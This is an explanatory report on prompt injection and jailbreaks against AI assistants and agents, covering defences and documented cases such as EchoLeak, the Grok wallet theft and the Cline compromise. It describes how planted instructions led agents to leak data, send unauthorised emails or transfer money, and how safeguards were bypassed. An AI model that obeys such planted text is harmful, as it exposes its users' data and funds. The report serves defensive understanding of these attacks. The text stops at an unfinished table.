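Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise an email from her colleague Lena. The email moves Friday's meeting to 3 p.m. and ends, "Please answer in French, because Marc is joining us." Lena was addressing her colleagues, but the model may still write the summary in French, because a request to answer in French looks much the same whoever wrote it.

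A prompt has no equivalent of the question mark in the database command. The programmer can label Lena's email as data, and David C notes that Microsoft found such labels make injection harder. But the labels are also tokens, and the model follows them because of its training, so it usually will but might not.

Separating data from instructions is also harder for an assistant than for the library's database. An author's name is never a command, but an email often contains requests that the user wants the assistant to carry out. If the office worker had said "do whatever Lena needs for Friday", the line about French would have been a legitimate instruction. Whether a sentence counts as data therefore depends partly on what the user wants, and an assistant that ignored every request in an email would be much less useful.

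### What the NCSC and OpenAI concluded

In his December 2025 assessment for the NCSC, David C argued that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads programmers to expect a similar fix. He preferred to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and wrote that there is a good chance nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Organisations can only make attacks less likely and less damaging, so a language model may be unsuitable for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

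OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

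In March 2026 OpenAI extended the comparison with scams. The most effective attacks had come to resemble the tricks people use on each other, so the company now aimed to limit the harm a deceived agent could do, as a shop limits the refunds one employee can give, as well as to recognise every malicious message.

Both organisations recommend managing the risk rather than waiting for a cure, but for different reasons. David C of the NCSC points to the way models process text, while OpenAI argues that agents, like employees, have to deal with liars. People have no enforced boundary between data and instructions either, and companies still trust them with email. If OpenAI's comparison is right, better judgement could greatly reduce the problem without any change in how models process text. The company expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a person would. OpenAI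 sells agents and has an interest in likening their failures to a familiar risk, but the NCSC has no such interest and gives similar advice.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to follow a ranking of sources like the one in OpenAI's rulebook. They show it conversations in which, for example, a web page contradicts the user, and reward it for following the user. The hard part is finding enough realistic attacks to train on.

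OpenAI automated the search for attacks with a model that plays the attacker. The attacking model proposes a text, and a simulator shows how the target agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacking model then revises the text and tries again. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do. It trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more recent attacking model that helped train the company's 2026 models.

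According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect injections in the company's own test, and its successor Astra resisted 99.79%. The attackers' success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such figures are shares of attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

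Astra did less well in an outside test by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from those contests and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol. At OpenAI's rate of 0.21% per attempt, 15 attempts could produce a success in about 3% of scenarios at most, so Gray Swan's attacks must have been more effective than OpenAI's.

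Anthropic has also used Gray Swan's tests. The figures below for Anthropic's models come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which covers late 2025, and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which covers July 2026.

| Model | Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% |
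| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |

The attacks differed between tests, so the improvement from one model to its successor is better evidence than the gap between companies. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September system card, notes that resistance to indirect injection has increased again since then.

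Repeated attempts also make attacks on Opus 4.5 more likely to succeed. A single attempt worked 4.7% of the time, 10 attempts succeeded at least once 33.6% of the time, and 100 attempts did so 63% of the time. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Failures therefore cluster, as they did when Wang and colleagues reran their replications of agent failures.

Training puts no new restrictions on what users can ask for, which makes it attractive to companies selling general assistants. But it makes a model less useful if the model learns to ignore too much, including requests from other people that the user wanted it to carry out. OpenAI says its training preserves the ability to complete legitimate tasks.

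### Classifiers

A deployer that can't retrain its model can screen incoming text with a classifier. This is a separate program, often another model, that decides whether the text contains an attack. The simplest classifiers search for known phrases, but David C warns against them because an attacker can evade them by rewording the attack.

OpenAI found that more sophisticated classifiers don't usually catch fully developed attacks either, because recognising one can be as hard as recognising a lie. A message that asks for an employee's address may come from a thief or from the payroll department, and the classifier often lacks the context to distinguish them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) objects to vendors that advertise products stopping 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker who sends 20 different messages can expect one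 to get through such a product. The deployer can make the classifier stricter, but then it will also block more legitimate messages.

Some classifiers check what the agent is about to do instead of what it has read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a system for the company's programming agent that does both. It scans incoming material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. A classifier then blocks actions that look destructive or stray from the user's request. The agent can look for a safer way to finish the job, so a false alarm disrupts the work less than stopping the whole task would.

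Anthropic commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times against each model. In auto mode, Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 each resisted all 720 attempts. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol with an automatic reviewer, failed in 5.83% of attempts. Without the reviewer it failed in 19.03%, so the reviewer prevented more than two-thirds of the failures.

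The model contributed more to Claude's result than the classifier did. With these safeguards off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The absence of successful attacks in 720 attempts is also less conclusive than it might seem. If repeated runs of a scenario usually turn out the same way, the test amounts to little more than 72 independent trials, and no successful attacks in 72 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%.

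### Attackers who adapt

Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not tailor them to the models in the test. Real attackers can study their target product and change their approach when an attack fails.

On 26 August 2026, soon after auto mode became the default in Claude Code, Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three of five runs. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that two versions of a variant worked in three of five and four of five runs. Rehberger cautioned that such small samples don't give a general success rate. The results still show that a system with a 0% attack success rate on a fixed test can fail more often than not against one well-chosen attack.

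Contests provide larger samples of attackers who adapt. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, for a total of 8,648 successful attacks, or nearly 19 per participant. The research paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, so the main developers know these results well.

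Attackers can also reuse some attacks across products. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, one of the organisers of Gray Swan's arena contest, reports that between 15% and 50% of the attacks in the arena also worked on other models. Participants had broken every agent in the arena, and Zou argues that fixed tests give a false sense of security.

Fixed tests also become too easy. OpenAI retired two of its injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly. But PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and benefits from alarming results, though its finding fits what happened in the contests.

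### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A deployer can also restrict what the agent can do, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Ordinary software enforces the restriction, so it holds even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three abilities that leaves an agent open to data theft: it can access private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. The office assistant that mailed a contract to a stranger had all three. The theft would have failed if the assistant had lacked access to the contract, had read only messages from trusted colleagues, or had been unable to send anything.

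The third ability is usually the easiest to give up. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out. But users can recreate the danger by connecting tools from different companies, and no single vendor can then prevent it.

OpenAI uses a broader version of the same idea, looking for a "source", through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a "sink", an ability that is dangerous if an attacker controls it. This covers harms other than theft. If text in a CV causes a recruiter's software to approve the applicant, the attacker succeeds even though no private data leaves the company. For data theft, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third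 party. The software then either blocks the transmission or shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval.

In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ordinary ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data out. The company says planted instructions can still make an answer wrong, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode "is not meant for everyone" because it reduces what ChatGPT can do. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed the mode because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

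Such rules can still have gaps. Anthropic's chat assistant had a rule restricting which web addresses it could visit, and the researcher Ayush Paul found an exception that let him extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap completely by changing the rule, like fixing an ordinary bug. A rule change couldn't have fully fixed the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

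### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich, is the closest thing agents have to a parameterised query. It separates the choice of which steps to take from the data those steps use.

Suppose the office worker asks an assistant to send Friday's minutes to the address in Lena's latest email. One model sees only this request. It writes a short program that finds the email, has a second model extract the address, finds the minutes and sends them there. The second model reads the email, but it has no tools and can't alter the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against security rules.

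If the email contains a stranger's instructions, they can't add a step, because the first model chose the steps without reading the email. They could still cause the second model to return the wrong address, so the software tracks where the data came from. A rule might let the assistant send minutes to anyone in the company but require the worker's approval for an outside address that came from an email.

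Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of tasks with these guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss is modest on average but differs greatly between kinds of task. CaMeL suits requests whose steps are clear in advance, but not requests like "deal with this morning's mail", where the assistant has to read the messages to find out what to do. Somebody also has to write the security rules, and a lie in an email can still end up in a summary.

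### Asking a person to approve

Many agents ask the user before they take a risky step. Atlas, for example, asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. This keeps the agent more useful than removing the ability would, provided that people read what they approve.

People asked to approve an AI agent's actions often fail to catch dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

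The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a programmer with something to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that asks for fewer approvals. But neither point easily explains such a large gap. Willison, who is often sceptical of vendors' security claims, accepted that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval, but added that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

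Real users are more likely to be as careful as the simulated user in Wang and colleagues' replications if requests are rare and easy to judge. In Claude Code, people rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A request to send the Harrow Falls contract to an outside address would probably get more attention than the fiftieth technical command in an afternoon.

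A written policy can also tell a model when to seek approval. OpenAI tested its models with and without such a policy on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data exfiltration stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). The tasks did not focus on planted instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about prompt injection, but they suggest that such a policy helps less as models become more careful on their own.

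### Is the problem permanent?

David C's argument explains why nobody can guarantee that present models will ignore a planted instruction, but it doesn't set a minimum failure rate, and rates have fallen quickly. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, so The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers. When Anthropic published the results for auto mode, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company should have called the article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation, and less than three weeks later Rehberger published his attack.

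Even a very low average can hide a serious weakness. Opus 5's 2.0% average in Gray Swan's test could mean that every scenario has a small chance of failing, or that one scenario in 50 fails every time. An attacker would much prefer the second, because they could reuse the attack.

Future models might receive instructions and data through separate channels, which could stop Lena's remark about French from changing the language of a summary. But if the user told the assistant to deal with Lena's mail, it would still have to decide which of her requests to carry out. It would need to judge whether she was entitled to ask and whether the message really came from her, and people with good judgement get this wrong too. Part of the problem would probably remain for any assistant that acts on strangers' messages, though failures might become rare enough for most uses.

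With present models, restricting what a product can do can rule out specific harms from prompt injection, though not every mistake. The claim that prompt injection can't be solved is therefore misleading for more restricted products. A translation program with no access to private files and no way to send messages can't leak a contract, though instructions planted in a document may still cause a bad translation. An agent built like CaMeL can prevent an email from adding steps to a task, whatever the email contains.

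Nobody yet knows how to build an assistant that can read anything, act on what it reads and reliably refuse every malicious request. Companies that sell assistants with such broad access today are relying on a low failure rate. If a company needs only a summary of the morning's mail, it can avoid that risk by removing the assistant's ability to send files.

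## Data leaks through indirect prompt injection

Removing an assistant's ability to send files may not stop leaks. In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, could not send email on its own. Researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could still get private data out of it by sending one email to one employee. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

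### How EchoLeak worked

Before answering a question, Copilot retrieves related material. Aim's own account, Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), lists the places it could search: the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, the company's internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees could question Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searched those emails too.

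The attacker's email contained instructions for the model, worded like ordinary guidance for the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, such as leave of absence, Copilot would retrieve the email and add it to the model's input, next to the company's private material. The model would then follow the instructions and, as in the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, use an automatically loaded image to leak the most sensitive information it could find.

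Security researchers call this a zero-click attack. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though she did have to ask Copilot about a subject related to the email. The instructions could also keep Copilot from citing the email as a source, so a broken image might have been the only sign she saw.

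Microsoft had expected such attacks and had three defences in place. A classifier scanned incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses. The classifier missed the email because the email read like a message from one person to another. Willison (2025) points out that the filter missed a less common way of writing a link, and that the approved addresses included a Microsoft service that would forward requests to other sites.

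### No known victims

Aim reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that repair work began in April and was completed in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim publicly disclosed the vulnerability on 11 June, and Microsoft rated it critical.

Nobody found any sign that attackers had used EchoLeak. According to Aim Security's customer Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists exploitation as "none". EchoLeak was therefore a vulnerability, not an incident. Microsoft had an interest in finding no victims, but it was well placed to look for them because the stolen data would have passed through one of its services. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it targeted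 a real product, but only researchers are known to have used it.

### What Microsoft could have fixed

Five things had to go wrong for EchoLeak to work.

| What went wrong | Was there a known remedy in January 2025? |
|---|---|
| Copilot put a stranger's email in the same input as private files | Yes, but it would have made Copilot less useful |
| The classifier missed the planted instructions | No reliable one |
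| The model followed the instructions | No |
| The filter left an outside image in the answer | Yes |
| The browser could reach the attacker through an approved service | Yes |

The unsolved problem was that the model followed instructions in planted text. The faults in the filter and in the list of approved addresses were ordinary web-security mistakes, and the danger they created was already known. Roman Samoilenko's image attack on ChatGPT became public in April 2023, and Microsoft fixed the same weakness in Bing Chat that June, 19 months before Aim's report. Microsoft knew that data could leave through images and had built two defences against it, but both had gaps.

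The gaps were hard to find because somebody had to know what each approved service could be made to do. The list of approved addresses that Ravia reproduces has more than two dozen entries, several of which cover whole families of Microsoft services. A much shorter list would have been easier to check, and users would probably have lost little, because few of them need Copilot's answers to show pictures from all over Microsoft's network.

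Reddy and Gujral compared possible defences and concluded that a strict browser rule would stop the leak even after the model had followed the attacker's instructions. They thought marking outside text as untrusted would make the model less likely to follow such instructions, but would not stop a zero-click leak by itself. They worked from public accounts and ran no experiments.

Keeping outsiders' emails away from private files would have been a more thorough remedy, but it would have made Copilot less useful, because an employee who wants help with a client's question often needs the client's email and the internal documents together. Reddy and Gujral suggest a compromise in which Copilot uses internal sources by default and adds outside material only when the user asks for it.

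It is unclear whether customers could have prevented the attack by changing Copilot's settings. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have done so, but Aim's page for customers says a company can configure Copilot to ignore outside email. Microsoft may have added this option when it fixed the flaw, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches let companies restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

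It was reasonable to expect Microsoft to close the routes by which data could leave, because the remedies were known, took little away from users, and did not depend on a better model. The best evidence is Microsoft's repair, which stopped EchoLeak in May 2025, when nobody knew how to train a model to ignore every planted instruction.

### Later leaks from Copilot

Closing those routes did not protect against ones that Microsoft had not yet found or built. In October 2025, BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* described an attack by the researcher Adam Logue that leaked recent company emails through diagrams that Copilot drew.

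In May 2026, images again provided a way to leak data, in Copilot Cowork, a version of the assistant that carries out tasks. It could send messages to the user's own inbox without asking for approval, which probably seemed harmless because the user was the only recipient. Willison (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that those messages could contain images from outside sites, so data could leak when the user opened a message. The data could include download links that worked without a password, which would have given an attacker whole files.

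A month later, researchers at the security company Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack that combined prompt injection with two conventional web flaws. One click by the victim could expose emails, security codes and confidential files. Varonis called the weakness critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) because the victim had to click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Microsoft had fixed the weakness by then.

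Varonis also found CoSnitch, an attack in which a web page planted instructions in Copilot's memory of a user when the user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions remained after the user changed passwords or switched devices. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that Microsoft learned of this in December 2025 and released a patch on 18 August 2026, and that only the personal version of Copilot was affected. That same week, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) mentioned an attack on the enterprise version that extracted a password from the user's inbox. Either these were two different attacks or one of the accounts is wrong about the product.

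Microsoft appears so often partly because Copilot attracts researchers by having access to many companies' mail and files. But the repeated discoveries suggest that Microsoft was adding features faster than it could check them for ways to leak data. The Copilot Cowork case is the hardest to excuse, because by May 2026 researchers had been reporting data leaks through images for three years.

### Other companies' agents

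Other companies' products have had similar weaknesses. PromptArmor showed that Rovo, an agent from the software company Atlassian, could leak support tickets and internal documents without the user clicking anything, despite settings that let a company restrict web searches (*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*). In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* described how Amazon's coding agent could leak data after a programmer opened a folder containing planted text and sent the agent a message. The following month, Antipov (2026) reported on SalesBleed, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*. The planted instructions sat in the record of a supposed sales prospect until an employee asked the agent to process the record.

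Press coverage sometimes groups quite different faults together. In July 2026 four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argued that they shared one flaw. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks but did not check that a person had made the click. Another extension in the same browser could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently.

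That attack exploited a missing check in Claude's own software, one that programmers have long known how to write. Claude followed the software's instructions and did not have to be fooled by planted text, so even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have leaked the same data.

### The Grok leak

Adversa AI, a security company, told xAI on 3 June 2026 that its chatbot Grok could leak a user's data. If the user asked Grok to summarise a prepared web page, disguised instructions on the page could lead Grok to open an outside web address containing the user's name, rough location, subscription level and prompts from that conversation. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* calls this a controlled proof of concept, not a confirmed breach.

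xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, Adversa's researcher Rony Utevsky told The Register for *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. Adversa tried again on 4 and 10 August. On 19 August, eleven weeks after the first report, the attack still worked, and Ars Technica found the leak still open when it published the next day.

The table compares this with other leaks whose dates are public.

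| Leak | Developer told | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, through images | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 |
| ChatGPT, through images | Early April 2023 | December 2023, in part |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| Grok | 3 June 2026 | Still open on 19 August 2026 |

Eleven weeks is not unusually long, since Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch. But Microsoft's researchers and outside finders kept EchoLeak and CoSnitch private until there was a fix, while Grok's users were exposed to an attack that anyone could read about.

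Utevsky said the same leak fails on Google's Gemini because Gemini's tool for running code cannot reach outside websites. xAI could have imposed a similar restriction without making Grok better at recognising planted instructions, so that unsolved problem doesn't explain the delay. The restriction would have removed a feature for some users.

xAI had also received earlier warnings. In 2024 a security researcher reported several ways of extracting data from Grok and spent weeks answering the company's questions. xAI closed every report as "Informational", a label for findings that need no repair, according to Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. When Adversa wrote in June 2026, then, both the failure class and leaks of this kind in xAI's own product had been public for well over a year.

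### Two cases with real losses

On 4 May 2026 an attacker used Grok to take cryptocurrency worth between $150,000 and $200,000. Bankrbot is a service that transfers cryptocurrency when people ask it to on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that deals with it, and Grok's account had one. The attacker gave that wallet a membership token that unlocked larger transfers, then sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok's reply contained a transfer order, and Bankrbot carried it out. The team behind Bankrbot blamed "a prompt-injection exploit", according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

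The attacker quickly sold the tokens. After people identified and contacted him, he returned about 80% of the money, according to PANews' *AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*. That would leave about $35,000 unrecovered.

Nobody can reliably prevent mistakes like Grok's. Bankrbot's mistake, treating a chatbot's public post as sufficient authority to move a large sum, was easier to avoid. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* lists approved recipients, spending limits and human confirmation as safeguards, all of which banks have used for decades. A spending limit of $100 would have left the attacker little to gain.

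The other case involved Cline, an AI coding assistant. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. In a statement that skybrian reposted, Cline said that anybody with a GitHub account could file a report for Claude to analyse, and that Claude had a tool for running commands. According to the security company Snyk, the researcher Adnan Khan privately reported on 1 January 2026 that an instruction planted in a bug report could lead, through a series of steps, to the theft of the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

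On 17 February somebody used one of those credentials to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated the program also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000, but the number of machines may be lower, because one programmer or automated system may download a program several times.

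The known harm was modest, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline said that no malicious code was delivered. Programmers had to remove an agent they had never asked for, which had full access to their computers. A criminal with the same credential could have sent them a program that steals passwords.

Prompt injection probably played a role, but this is less certain than in the Bankrbot theft. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that the attacker "reportedly" used it, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody had publicly confirmed how the attacker got the credential. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the attacker found Khan's test before Khan announced it and reused it against the agent that sorted bug reports.

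Cline had 47 days between Khan's report and the attack. According to the security blog post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, the attack would have been prevented by one change alone, a publishing method that requires proof of where a release comes from, so that a stolen credential is useless on its own. Cline adopted this method after the attack. It also began work on a formal process for handling vulnerability reports, with deadlines, which suggests that Khan's warning had not reached the right person in time.

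### Signs of criminal interest

Criminals are attempting indirect prompt injection on the public web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched a collection of two to three billion web pages a month and found pages with instructions planted for AI agents. The security company Forcepoint also found such pages. In July 2026 another security company, Zscaler, reported websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). These pages are attempts, and they do harm only if an agent with access to something valuable reads them and follows the instructions.

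There is also a small market for indirect prompt injection tools. Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that Proofpoint, which sells email security, found criminals advertising subscriptions to such tools on closed forums. The sellers expect buyers, but the tools may not work, since criminals also sell each other many products that don't. There is no confirmed victim of either the tools or the planted pages.

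### Why demonstrations outnumber incidents

Nine of the attacks on products from Microsoft, xAI, Amazon, Salesforce and Atlassian were demonstrations. Only the Bankrbot and Cline cases were incidents. The larger catalogue by Wang and colleagues contains 76 demonstrations and 2 incidents.

Some databases do not separate research demonstrations from attacks that harmed someone. The OECD runs a monitor with AI-generated entries, and its entry on Adversa's research, *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), describes Grok's use as "directly linked to harm". Its entry on the Bankrbot theft, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), uses similar wording, but in that case somebody lost money. Counting both entries as incidents would give two cases of harm instead of one.

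Part of the gap comes from who publishes the attacks. Aim, Varonis, PromptArmor and Adversa all sell security products or services, and a striking demonstration is good advertising. Researchers also usually wait for a fix before they publish, so criminals read about an attack that no longer works. EchoLeak was fixed before it was published, which was a success for private reporting.

Unnoticed thefts probably account for another part. Bankrbot's transfer appeared on a public blockchain, and the false version of Cline appeared in a public software registry, so outsiders could see both within hours. A theft through an office assistant would leave no public record, and a company that found out later might prefer to keep quiet. The only two known incidents could hardly have stayed hidden, which suggests that there may be others that did.

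Criminals may also have easier options. The sender of an EchoLeak email had to wait for an employee to ask about the right subject, and then got only what was in the model's input at that moment. An ordinary phishing email that captures a password gives access to the whole mailbox. This would explain a low number of thefts even if detection were perfect, but phishing's advantage will shrink as companies give agents more access and more power to act.

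Of these explanations, undetected theft matters most for judging the danger, and developers could test it. After closing a route for stealing data, they could search their logs for earlier uses of it and publish the result, as Microsoft did in brief for EchoLeak. If many such searches found nothing, that would be good evidence that criminals have rarely used these attacks.

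## Jailbreaks and the misuse that followed

A jailbreak leaves better evidence than a theft through an office assistant because the attacker is a user. The attacker's conversation with the model usually passes through the developer's servers, and a developer that looks for misuse can read it. In three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, attackers got past a model's safeguards and then used the model to break into other people's computers.

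### Why training a model to refuse leaves gaps

The standard explanation of jailbreaks comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traces them to two weaknesses in safety training that it calls competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers reward a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful ones. They also penalise it for refusing harmless requests, so it can't refuse whenever it has doubts. For example, a worried parent and a poisoner could both ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model has to decide whether to answer without knowing which of them is asking. An attacker looks for a request that makes the model more likely to help.

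Mismatched generalization means that refusal training covers fewer situations than the model can handle. Pre-training gives a model some competence in an enormous range of subjects and styles, but developers teach it to refuse with a much smaller set of examples. Similarly, a shop might train its cashiers to check customers' ages before selling alcohol, then start a delivery service without training the drivers.

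Better models don't automatically fix either weakness, because refusal training has more to cover when a model can do more. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public contest. The scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

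### Classifiers and what they cost

Much of that effort has gone into classifiers that screen conversations and can stop the model's reply. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

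*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that needs much less computation because it works in two stages. While the model writes, a simple formula called a linear probe scores how suspicious the exchange is, using numbers the model has already computed. The most suspicious 5.5% of traffic goes to a small language model, which reads the reply together with the question. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the reply. Because the probe can't stop a reply by itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying many users.

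The new system uses 3.5% as much computation as the one it replaced. If the older system used about as much as the first published version, the new one adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. That figure includes any requests that deserved refusal, so the share refused wrongly would be smaller.

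To test the system, Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get it to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one attack that worked on most of the questions and none that worked on all eight. Testers of the older system had found 13 attacks that worked on most questions in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The new system is probably stronger, but one success in a single test is too little evidence to be sure.

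With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the reward programme found ways to make an intermediate version answer all the questions. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two known attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. But they expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less. The institute's jailbreaks already extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

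### How long experts need to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute has a red team, staff who pose as attackers. By December 2025 the team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a range of harmful requests. The time this took varied greatly. The first row of the table comes from the institute's report, and the other two from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of its red team.

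| What the institute compared | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
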